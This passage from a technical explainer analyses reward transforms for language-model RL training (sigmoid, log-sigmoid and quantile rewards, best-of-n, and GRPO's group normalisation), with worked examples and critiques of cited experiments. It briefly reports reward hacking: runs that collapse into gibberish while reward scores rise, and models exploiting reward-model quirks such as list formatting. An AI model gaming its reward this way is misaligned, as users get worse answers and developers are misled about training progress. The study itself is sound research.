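Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward, which replaces a score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of an output from the reference policy for the same prompt. With several reference outputs, the method averages the resulting values. Subtracting r_ref removes the prompt's offset. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the new score is the probability that a person would prefer the output to one from the reference policy. With many reference outputs, this is the reward that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed.

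Scores from any reward model now lie between 0 and 1, so the odds multiplier has the same limit as with a 0/1 checker, e^(1/β). Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main experiments, which gives a limit of e²⁰⁰, or about 7×10⁸⁶.

The point at which the sigmoid effectively levels off therefore depends on β. An output that scores Δ points above the reference output has a squashed score within about e^(−Δ) of the maximum of 1. Further improvement matters little once this remainder is smaller than β, which happens when Δ exceeds log(1/β), or 3 points at β = 0.05 and 5.3 points at β = 0.005. At β = 0.005, the squashed score still multiplies the odds of an output 5 points above the reference output, relative to one 3 points above it, by about 3,500. With raw scores, the factor would be e⁴⁰⁰.

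### Conditioning on a good output

Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of the sigmoid, so the score becomes log σ(r − r_ref). They derive it by asking what training should achieve. They call an output good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference output, which the Bradley–Terry model predicts with probability σ(r − r_ref). The ideal policy would be the reference policy conditioned on its output being good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to

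π_ref(y|x)·σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)).

At β = 1, this is the tilted optimum for a score of log σ(r − r_ref).

In the running example with B as the reference output, A, B and C are good with probabilities 0.993, 0.5 and 0.119. An output from the reference policy is good 31 per cent of the time. At β = 1, A's amplification is 0.993/0.31, or about 3.2. No output's amplification can exceed 1/0.31, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

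At other values of β, the optimal policy weights each output by its probability of being good, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.05, this is like requiring 20 independent judges to all find the output good. A would pass 87 per cent of the time and B about once in a million, so A gets nearly all the probability.

The log-sigmoid never rises above 0 but has no lower limit. Far below the reference score, it falls by about one point for each point the raw score falls, so training can suppress bad outputs as strongly as it would with raw scores. As the log-sigmoid approaches 0, differences between scores almost vanish. For the two responses that people prefer to a good reference answer 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time, it cuts the odds multiplier from 10 to 1.01 at β = 1, and from about 10²⁰ to 1.2 at β = 0.05.

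The reference score sets the level above which further improvement adds little reward. Wang and colleagues suggest using the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores for each prompt, which the model can reach and where the reward model is probably still reliable. To estimate it for helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores. For harmlessness, they used the scores of stock refusals as the reference.

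They also tested the two parts of the transform separately. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference to the results, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction did worse than using raw scores. The effect of any non-linear transform depends on the scores' offset. For example, if a prompt's scores are 108, 103 and 101, the log-sigmoid without the subtraction is practically zero for all three outputs.

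The log-sigmoid also changes the effect of adding several rewards. Adding the transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities, which gives the probability that an output is good in both respects if the two judgements are independent. Wang and colleagues compare an output with a 90 per cent chance of being good in each respect with one that has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. The two outputs' raw scores have about the same sum, so training on them at β = 1 would leave the odds between the outputs unchanged. Training on the transformed scores would multiply the odds of the balanced output relative to the other by 1.8.

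### Replacing scores with ranks

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each score with its quantile q, the probability that an output from the reference policy scores the same or lower. So the best possible output has a quantile of 1, and a median output has 0.5.

If the scores for a prompt are continuous, so that ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the original distribution. This makes the normaliser easy to calculate:

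Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

It is the same for every prompt and every reward model. Dividing exp(q/β) by Z gives the amplification of an output with quantile q. For the top output, this is

e^(1/β) / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)) = 1 / (β(1 − e^(−1/β))),

which is very close to 1/β when β is small. At β = 0.05 it is 20, while the range bound is e²⁰.

The bound is so loose because it allows for one output scoring far above all the others, which can't happen with quantile scores. Half of the outputs always score above 0.5, and one in twenty above 0.95. At β = 0.05, the optimum moves most of its probability to roughly the top 5 per cent of outputs, which can only make them about 20 times as likely. The odds of the best output against the worst do change by the full factor of e²⁰, because training can make the worst outputs extremely rare.

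| β | Highest amplification | Range bound, e^(1/β) | Share of reference outputs that gain probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 5×10⁸ | 15% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3×10⁴³ | 5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2×10⁴³⁴ | 0.7% |

With ranked scores, a behaviour that occurs once in a billion reference outputs stays below one in a million as long as β is at least about 0.001. The whole policy also moves much less from the reference. At β = 0.05, KL(π‖π_ref) at the optimum is about 2 nats, compared with 200 nats for raw Gaussian scores with a spread of 1.

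Ties make the formula inexact. In the running example, A, B and C have quantiles of 1, 0.99 and 0.5. A's lead of 5 points over B shrinks to 0.01, and at β = 0.05 A's probability rises only from 1 per cent to 2.4 per cent. The ceiling of about 1/β still holds, because counting tied outputs as "the same or lower" can only raise the quantiles and therefore Z. If tied outputs counted as half instead, the quantiles would be 0.995, 0.745 and 0.25, and A's probability would be 75 per cent, an amplification of 75.

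The extreme case is a checker that scores every answer 0 or 1. If the model solves a problem with probability p, correct answers have a quantile of 1 and wrong ones 1 − p, so training would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(p/β). At β = 0.05, this multiplier is 22,000 for a problem the model solves half the time but only 1.2 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, so training would have the least effect on the hardest problems. Matrenok and colleagues treat rewards with few possible values separately and calculate Z for them directly.

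The exact normaliser, Z, is mainly useful for training. Methods such as DPO compare two outputs so that Z cancels, because estimating it from raw scores is impractical at small β. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, for Gaussian scores with a spread of 1 and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Their method uses the exact Z, so it can train on single outputs, adjusting the policy until log(π/π_ref) for each output matches q/β − log Z.

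The method estimates q by scoring between 1 and 20 outputs from the reference policy for each prompt. With a single reference output, the estimate is either 0 or 1. Even then, the target amplification never exceeds about 1/β.

The trained policy can still exceed that limit. When Matrenok and colleagues trained on the reference policy's own outputs, the average probability of those outputs fell at every β they tried, from 0.0001 to 0.1, so probability must have moved to outputs outside the training data. With small β, the models improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply. Matrenok and colleagues consider small β too risky when training has to preserve many different abilities, although their best chat results came from β = 0.0003.

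They suggest instead training for several rounds at a larger β, with the latest policy as the new reference each time. For a fixed reward, N rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/N. But if each round also recalculates the quantiles under the new reference policy, the limits on how much each round can amplify an output multiply. At β = 0.1, each round can amplify an output at most about tenfold, so six rounds could amplify it about a million times relative to the original model.

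The table compares the transforms on the running example. The log-sigmoid uses B as the reference output.

| Transform | Scores of A, B, C | Largest possible range | Amplification of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 3, 1 | Unknown | 73 | 100 |
| Clipping at ±5 | 5, 3, 1 | 10 | 12 | 100 |
| Min–max | 1, 0.29, 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 100 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.01, −0.69, −2.13 | No floor | 3.2 | 100 |
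| Sigmoid | 0.99, 0.69, 0.31 | 1 | 1.6 | 90 |
| Quantile | 1, 0.99, 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling shifts a model's outputs without training. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an output only if that output is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's reference probability. The method therefore amplifies an output's probability by a factor of at most n, whatever scores the reward model gives. In the running example with n = 20, it returns A whenever A appears at least once, which happens 18 per cent of the time.

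If the score is log q instead of the quantile q, the tilted optimum is proportional to π_ref·q^(1/β), and it amplifies the top output by exactly 1/β + 1. Best-of-n amplifies an output at quantile q by n·q^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The two policies are identical when n = 1/β + 1, so β = 0.05 corresponds to the best of 21 samples. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the optimum for plain quantiles as an approximation of the same policy. In their preliminary tests, the logarithm worked slightly less well than plain quantiles.

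Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a softer version, which picks one of the n samples with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Their argument bounds its amplification by

n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−range/β)).

This is at most the smaller of n and exp(range/β), so the number of samples limits the shift when β is small, and the reward range limits it when β is large. For ordinary best-of-n, KL(π‖π_ref) is at most log n − 1 + 1/n, or about 2.1 nats for n = 21.

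Limiting amplification does not make a reward model reliable, and a flaw that already appears in a few per cent of outputs needs little amplification to become common. Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with a one-billion-parameter model on a set of adversarial prompts, using another language model to judge quality. With a weak reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of many samples made the answers worse, and soft best-of-n reduced the damage.

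### The Preference as Reward experiments

Fu and colleagues tested the transforms with PPO on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and trained a reward model that ranked about 70 per cent of test pairs correctly. They then ran PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.005 throughout. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained models' answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

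| Transform | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Mean and deviation, running | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Clipping to mean ± one deviation, running | 0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Min–max, running | 67% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| Log-sigmoid | 48% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Sigmoid (Preference as Reward) | 71% | 1,207 | 5.1 |
| Starting model | 50% | 899 | 4.6 |

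Three of the runs collapsed completely. A model trained with unshaped scores answered a request for slides about chip design with a meaningless string of aerospace and technical terms. The reward-model score had kept rising in these runs while the win rate fell.

The comparison is between models after a fixed amount of training, so it can miss a good model produced earlier in a run that collapses near the end of the epoch. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is giving developers more time to stop training before the model deteriorates. When Fu and colleagues extended training to two epochs, the win rate of the min–max run declined, while that of the sigmoid run stayed high.

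One reference output per prompt worked about as well as ten. A sigmoid without a reference output did considerably worse, consistent with what Wang and colleagues found for the uncentred log-sigmoid.

In further PPO runs on a different preference dataset, unshaped scores led to reward hacking or collapse with Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not with Qwen3-4B. The sigmoid prevented the collapses and made little difference for Qwen3-4B.

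### Bounded scores or a stronger penalty?

Fu and colleagues conclude that the reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. But all their main runs used the same KL coefficient, β, and the transforms change the scale of the scores as well as their shape. Shrinking the scores makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, so a larger β might have had the same effect without any bound.

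The known range can hardly have restrained the sigmoid run directly, since it permits an odds multiplier of 7×10⁸⁶. The sigmoid's slope is more informative. It is steepest where an output scores the same as the reference output, and there one raw point adds a quarter of a point to the reward. A coefficient of 0.005 then restrains the policy as strongly as 0.02 would with raw scores. Three points above the reference, the slope is only 0.045 and the equivalent coefficient is 0.11, so the sigmoid in effect strengthens the penalty as scores rise.

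The contrast between min–max scaling and normalisation suggests that the scale of the scores matters. Both methods only shift and divide the scores, and neither levels off, yet one run reached a win rate of 67 per cent and the other collapsed. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation, while min–max scaling divides by the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which is about eight standard deviations if 33,000 scores are roughly Gaussian. At a coefficient of 0.005, a difference of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds by e²⁰⁰ after normalisation, but only by about e²⁵ after min–max scaling. The running statistics also behave differently during training, so scale may not be the whole explanation.

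In another set of runs, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with unshaped scores lowered the reward-model score and improved the win rate. Capping the scores at a fixed ceiling, such as 5, had a similar effect, and lower ceilings helped more. Fu and colleagues treat both results as evidence for bounded rewards. However, raising the coefficient has the same effect on the optimum as dividing all scores by a constant, which doesn't bound them, so the KL result supports the simpler explanation at least as well.

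Scale can also affect PPO through the critic, which has to predict the rewards and makes large errors when they are large. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was much more stable with the sigmoid. They also prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)² when every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, where γ is the factor by which PPO discounts later rewards. At their γ of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain the stability. A more useful limit is that a score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, but dividing raw scores by a large enough constant would also make their variance small.

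Wang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that shape matters in its own right, because they compared models at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at a range of KL coefficients, using either raw scores or the log-sigmoid. On helpfulness, the log-sigmoid runs needed smaller coefficients to reach the same divergences (0.02 to 0.14, compared with 0.09 to 0.29 for raw scores). The log-sigmoid models had higher win rates at every level of divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge.

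At about the same divergence, the models trained with the log-sigmoid also had fewer very high and very low scores than those trained with raw scores. They relied less on tricks that the reward model scores too highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Rescaling the scores alone could not produce these differences, because it only changes which penalty coefficient gives a particular divergence. With raw scores, training can keep changing the model to improve answers that are already good, while the log-sigmoid directs the change towards prompts where the answers are still poor.

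Matrenok and colleagues also tuned β and the learning rate separately for each method. On chat instructions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their quantile method reached length-controlled win rates of 50.6 and 49.8 per cent on two datasets. REBEL, which trains on differences between raw scores, reached 46.3 and 39.5 per cent. With a Mistral model, the quantile method beat REBEL by 3.7 and 7.3 points. REBEL also differs in needing pairs of outputs, so these gaps can't be attributed to the transform alone.

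A bound is also less helpful if the reward model is already unreliable below it. Fu and colleagues found that the predicted preference over the reference output matched the judge's win rate well up to about 0.8, and less well above that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a raw lead of only 1.4 points. The sigmoid reward can still rise by 0.2 from there to its maximum of 1, which at a β of 0.005 can multiply the odds by e⁴⁰, or about 2×10¹⁷. Capping the lead at 1.4 points would remove that incentive. A much larger β would too, but it would also weaken training where the reward model is accurate.

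The sigmoid made less difference under GRPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate of the unshaped run fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 during training, while the sigmoid run ended near 0.62. With Gemma2-2B both runs were stable, and with Qwen3-4B the unshaped run finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the absence of a critic. The scale explanation also predicts a smaller effect, because GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation within each group, which cancels any constant factor before the KL penalty enters the loss.

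## How does GRPO's scaling by group change the ratio?

GRPO divides each output's centred score by the spread of scores in its group, so the scale of the reward model cancels and the group size, rather than the reward range, limits the shift. The division also weakens the KL penalty on prompts whose outputs all score about the same. A single reported β therefore corresponds to a different effective β on every prompt, and these values change as the policy learns.

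### Advantages without a scale

In a group of G outputs with scores r₁ to r_G, output i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − m)/s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the G scores. If every score r becomes a·r + c, with a positive, the mean becomes a·m + c and the deviation a·s, so a and c both cancel. In the running example, raw scores of 8, 3 and 1 give the same advantages as 800, 300 and 100.

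The advantages are also bounded. If s is the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by G, the advantages in a group sum to 0 and their squares sum to G. Suppose one advantage is a. The others sum to −a, so their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1). Then a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives a ≤ √(G − 1). If two advantages differ by d, their squares sum to at least d²/2, so d ≤ √(2G). In a group of 16, no advantage exceeds 3.9 and no two advantages differ by more than 5.7.

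With GRPO's scaling, an extreme score can't produce an extreme advantage, but it can hide the differences between all the other outputs in the group. Suppose a group of 16 from the running example contains one A, eight Bs and seven Cs. The mean is 2.44, the standard deviation is 1.73, and the advantages of A, B and C are 3.21, 0.32 and −0.83. If the reward model scored A at 800 instead of 8, A's advantage would rise only to 3.87. But B and C would get −0.25 and −0.26, so training on this group would no longer push the policy to prefer B to C.

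In a group of two, the higher score always gets an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Averaged over many pairs, an output's advantage is the probability that it beats another output from the current policy minus the probability that it loses. At the start of training in the running example, this gives A 0.99, B 0.49 and C −0.50. A's lead over B is now about half of B's lead over C, although in raw scores A leads B by 5 points and B leads C by 2. With pairs, GRPO is in effect a ranking method, like the quantile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues, except that it compares each output with outputs from the current policy instead of the reference policy. Larger groups keep more information about how large the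 differences are.

### A range bound set by the group size

The effect on the odds depends on how the KL penalty is applied. We assume that the loss contains an exact β·KL(π‖π_ref) term outside the advantage, so dividing by s does not change it. (GRPO's own estimate of the penalty can have a different gradient.) We also ignore ratio clipping. Training can then stop only at a policy where the average advantage of an output minus β·log(π/π_ref) is the same for every output. At such a policy, the odds multiplier between two outputs is exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their average advantages.

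This gap can be larger than the gap within any one group. If two rare outputs never appear in the same group, and all the other outputs score in the middle, the better one always gets √(G − 1) and the worse one −√(G − 1). The largest possible gap between averages is 2√(G − 1), which replaces the reward range in the bound.

| Group size | Largest advantage | Largest gap within a group | Largest gap between averages | Limit on the odds multiplier at β = 0.04 |
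|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5×10²¹ |
| 8 | 2.6 | 4 | 5.3 | 3×10⁵⁷ |
| 16 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 1×10⁸⁴ |
| 64 | 7.9 | 11.3 | 15.9 | 2×10¹⁷² |

A developer can compute this limit without knowing anything about the reward model, but it is far too loose for a safety argument at ordinary values of β. Keeping the multiplier at or below 1,000 with groups of 16 would require a β of at least 1.1.

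### A different effective β for every prompt

In very large groups, the group mean m and standard deviation s approach the mean and standard deviation of the current policy's scores on that prompt. As long as s stays the same, the effective β is s·β, as with normalisation in PPO, except that in GRPO each prompt has its own s.

For a checker that returns 0 or 1 and a prompt that the policy solves with probability p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)). Correct answers get an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and wrong ones −√(p/(1 − p)). The gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the logarithm of the odds multiplier is

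1/(β√(p(1 − p))).

The table gives this quantity at β = 0.04, along with the value for groups of 16, where the sampled mean and standard deviation vary between groups.

| Success rate of the current policy | Effective β | Log odds multiplier, very large groups | Groups of 16 | No division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 50 | 48 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 83 | 71 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0040 | 251 | 93 | 25 |
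| 0.001 | 0.0013 | 791 | 96 | 25 |

The large-group formula overstates the effect on hard prompts. When one answer in a thousand is correct, a group of 16 almost never contains two correct answers. A lone correct answer always gets an advantage of 3.9, whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a million, so the log odds multiplier levels off at about 97.

For a 0/1 checker, these differences hardly change the optimum at small β. Even without the division, a log multiplier of 25 raises a success rate of 1 per cent so far that only about one answer in a billion fails. The division matters more when β is near 1, when scores are graded, or when training stops long before the optimum and the balance between reward and penalty determines the direction of each update.

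The effective β also changes during training. As a prompt's success rate rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, its effective β rises fivefold, and the penalty holds the policy back more. As the rate then approaches 100 per cent, the effective β falls again. A running normaliser can cause the same feedback in PPO, but in GRPO it acts on each prompt separately, so averaging over the rest of the dataset doesn't slow it down. Small groups limit this feedback because, once nearly every answer is correct, most groups contain only correct answers and all their advantages are zero. The penalty then acts alone and pulls the policy back until wrong answers reappear.

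### Mroueh's recursion

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where this feedback leads for 0/1 rewards. He treats training as a series of rounds. In each round, the policy from the previous round fixes the mean and deviation, and the new policy is the exact optimum for those advantages with a KL penalty towards the unchanging reference policy. He also adds a small constant ε to the variance, so the deviation becomes √(p(1 − p) + ε). If p_ref is the reference policy's success rate and p_n the rate after round n, his result can be written as

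log(p_n/(1 − p_n)) = log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) + 1/(β√(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε)).

Each round's shift starts from the reference policy's odds, so shifts don't accumulate across rounds. The previous round affects the result only by changing the size of the shift.

If the success rate settles, it settles at a fixed point, a value that the recursion maps to itself. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above p_ref, so in this model GRPO always improves on the reference policy. A prompt can have more than one fixed point. With p_ref = 0.21, β = 1 and Mroueh's ε of 0.00001, the first round raises the success rate to 76 per cent, and later rounds bring it down to about 70. Without division by the spread, the optimum would be 42 per cent. A success rate near 100 per cent is also a fixed point, because the spread almost vanishes there and the penalty has practically no weight. A policy that got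 above about 93 per cent, perhaps by learning from similar prompts, would move to that second point. The final policy can therefore depend on the path of training as well as on the reward, the reference policy and β.

The recursion may also fail to settle, as Mroueh finds at β = 5 and p_ref = 0.001. The first round raises the success rate from 0.1 to 35 per cent. The scores then vary much more, so the log shift drops from 6.3 to 0.4, and the next round brings the success rate back down to 0.15 per cent. A real run would probably swing less, because it re-estimates the scores' standard deviation long before it reaches each optimum, and it could settle at a fixed point of about 0.9 per cent.

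ε limits the log shift to at most 1/(β√ε), which is 316/β for Mroueh's value of ε. Without ε, the shift would be infinite at success rates of 0 and 1, and the proof that a fixed point exists would fail. In actual groups of 16 scored by a 0/1 checker, ε hardly matters. A group with both correct and wrong answers has a variance of at least 0.059, thousands of times larger than ε, and if the answers are all correct or all wrong, the numerator is zero whatever ε is.

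The constant ε matters more for graded scores. Suppose 16 equally good outputs get scores that differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Without ε, GRPO would turn this noise into advantages of the usual size. With an ε of 0.00001 under the square root, the advantages shrink to about 30 per cent of that size. The choice of ε therefore depends on the scale of the scores, because ε has to be large compared with the noise and small compared with real differences.

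### The GSM8K run

Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. He used groups of 16, β = 0.1 and a reward for correct answers. He sampled 50 answers to each of 1,319 test problems before and after one pass over the training problems. Average success rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent.

The predicted optimum is far higher. Since p(1 − p) is at most a quarter, the log odds shift is at least about 2/β, which is 20 here and multiplies the odds of success by nearly half a billion. A problem the starting model solves once in 50 attempts should end up with about one failure in ten million attempts. The averages in the run correspond to multiplying the odds by only 2.3. That is a log odds shift of 0.8, about 4 per cent of the smallest shift the theory allows. This comparison is rough, because averaging over problems hides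 large differences between them and the model did not train on the test problems.

Mroueh also tracked the average distance between each problem's success rate and its fixed point. The distance shrank during training and then stopped shrinking, and he attributes the stop to computational and statistical errors. Success rates on some problems climbed quickly to 100 per cent, while others oscillated, as the recursion allows.

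Success rates barely changed on problems where the measured starting rate was zero. He counts this as agreement with the theory, since a true rate of zero would stay at zero. But a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 95 per cent chance of showing no successes in 50 samples, and the theory predicts near-certain success on that problem after training. A simpler explanation is that the policy rarely or never sampled a correct answer, so training had little or nothing to reinforce. The run is good evidence that GRPO raises success rates, but weak evidence that the fixed points predict where a run of ordinary length will end.

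### Other ways to scale

The simplest alternative is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does this to remove a bias related to question difficulty (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025, *Uncalibrated Reasoning*). It also removes the division by output length. DeepSeek-V3.2 omits the standard deviation too, according to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

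Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation makes the effective β the same for all prompts. It equals β·G/(G − 1), slightly above β because each output's own score is part of the mean. But the scale of the reward model matters again, and so does its unknown range. This is not a problem for a 0/1 checker, whose range is known, but with a learned reward model it removes the only guarantee that division provides, which is that the scale of the scores doesn't matter.

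Removing the division by the group's standard deviation without changing β also changes the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. Scores between 0 and 1 have a population standard deviation of at most 0.5, so removing the division makes the penalty at least twice as strong. On a prompt with a 1 per cent success rate, the penalty becomes about ten times as strong if the groups are large. An experiment that removes the division for such scores at a fixed β therefore also tests a stronger penalty. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation above 1, removing the division weakens the penalty instead. In the running example the reference spread is 1.16, so the effective β at the start would fall from 1.16β to β.

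Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of all the scores in a batch, while subtracting either the batch mean or each group's own mean. The effective β is then β times the batch standard deviation, which is the same for every prompt in that batch. The reward model's scale still cancels, but as in PPO, the batch standard deviation also includes differences between prompts. If half the prompts have a success rate of 1 per cent and half have 99 per cent, the standard deviation is about 0.1 within each prompt but 0.5 across the batch.

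| Method | Effective β | Log odds multiplier at β = 0.04, p = 0.5 | Same at p = 0.01 | Does the reward model's scale cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean and group deviation (GRPO) | β × group deviation | 50 | 251 | Yes |
| Group mean and batch deviation | β × batch deviation | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | β | 25 | 25 | No |

The table is for a 0/1 checker and very large groups, in a batch where half of all answers are correct.

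Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared several of these options on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Each batch held 1,024 answers, eight for each of 128 prompts. On the base models, which had no instruction training, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy curves than dividing by the group standard deviation. Combined with a loss that gives every token equal weight, this method also outperformed standard GRPO and DAPO, a more elaborate variant.

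They explain the advantage by saying that dividing by the batch deviation makes the updates smaller. For a 0/1 checker, this is only partly right. A group of eight in which one answer scores differently from the rest has a deviation of 0.33, so dividing by the batch deviation shrinks its updates only when between one eighth and seven eighths of the batch is correct. An evenly split group has a deviation of 0.5, the maximum for 0/1 scores, so its updates never shrink. The main effect is to shift weight from lopsided groups to evenly split ones.

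Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested training without dividing by the standard deviation. This made training more stable on easy problems, where almost all answers soon become correct, but made little difference on hard ones. However, they ran this test with the batch mean and batch standard deviation, which allow an advantage of up to √1023, or about 32. With groups of eight, the group standard deviation allows at most about 2.6, so the instability they found is weak evidence against GRPO's own scaling.

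### The argument for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by s as a way to set the step size. Dividing all the advantages for a prompt by s also divides its gradient by s, so prompts with a small spread get larger steps. In a simplified model with one correct answer per prompt, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's average reward is at most proportional to the variance p(1 − p). Low variance therefore means low curvature, so the gradient changes slowly and a longer step is safe.

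If the gradients of different prompts don't interfere with one another, the convergence bound for GRPO is the bound for training without the division, multiplied by a factor of 2.5 times the average spread (standard deviation) of rewards within a group. Dividing by the spread therefore improves the bound if the average spread is below 0.4, which is the spread at a success rate of 20 or 80 per cent. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the factor fell below 1 early on and ended at 0.47.

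They tested this with groups of eight. On GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the methods were indistinguishable for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, training accuracy was higher with division by the group deviation than with no division, by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but did not disappear. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a training set it had already mostly solved, three seeds showed no clear difference between dividing by the group deviation, dividing by the batch deviation and not dividing. On a harder set, dividing by the group deviation again did better, but this was tested with only one seed.

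These results conflict with those of Liu, Liu and colleagues, who found the batch standard deviation better. The two comparisons used different models, data and losses, so neither shows which is better in general.

The theory of Ge and colleagues has no KL penalty, which limits what it can justify. Without a penalty, dividing by s changes how fast each prompt improves and how the model's capacity is split among prompts, but not which policy is best for a single prompt. With a penalty outside the advantage, dividing by s also changes which policy is best. An argument about step size supports dividing a prompt's whole gradient, including the penalty, which would leave the effective β unchanged.

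Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that picks prompts with probability proportional to the spread of their rewards, then divides their updates by that spread. The two factors cancel on average, so the updates follow the ordinary average reward, while each step keeps its adapted size. On the mostly solved training set, IS-GRPO did slightly better than the other methods because it stops choosing prompts the model always solves.

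### The arguments against

When the correct answer to a prompt is random, the division can change which output is best. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict the probability of an event, such as a gene perturbation having a strong effect in a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest for an honest prediction.

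Suppose an event happens 70 per cent of the time, and the policy predicts either 0.7 or 0.9. When the event happens, 0.9 scores 0.25 points more. When it doesn't, 0.7 scores 1.10 points more. On average, the true probability of 0.7 scores 0.15 points more. But all the outputs in a group face the same outcome, and with only two distinct predictions, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the gap the same size whether or not the event happens. The large penalty for overconfidence then counts no more than the small bonus, so training favours 0.9, which scores higher 70 per cent of the time.

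Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic test used 20 categories of question with different true probabilities. GRPO pushed every prediction to the lowest or highest value available. The expected calibration error, the average distance between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real gene experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was about the same with and without the division, since it depends only on which side of 50 per cent a prediction falls.

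When each output has a fixed score, division can only change how strongly the policy favours high scores. Here it reverses the order of two outputs, so no choice of β could correct the reversal. The same problem could affect other rewards with a random component shared by the whole group, such as the verdict of one randomly chosen rater.

Another objection is that the division gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight in training relative to other prompts. Liu, Cao and colleagues measure a prompt's weight by the sum of the absolute advantages in its group. For a 0/1 checker, this is 2G√(p(1 − p)) with the division and 2G·p(1 − p) without it. Under GRPO, a prompt solved 1 per cent of the time has 20 per cent of the weight of a prompt solved half the time, compared with 4 per cent without the division. Whether that is a bias or a benefit depends on how much the developer wants training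 to focus on the hardest and easiest prompts.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is clearly harmful in some applications. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a planner for self-driving cars, which generates movements much as a language model generates tokens. The reward is zero if the car collides or leaves the drivable area, and otherwise depends on comfort, speed and progress. After pre-training, nearly 80 per cent of groups contained no safety violation, and their scores differed mainly in matters such as comfort. Dividing by the standard deviation gave these small differences about the same weight as the difference between a crash and a safe drive. Tang and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a fixed constant c, so groups with crashes again produced the largest updates.

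### Several rewards at once

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for correctness and one for format, and apply GRPO to the sum. Each reward's share of the advantage depends on how much it varies within the group, so the reward that varies most has the largest share.

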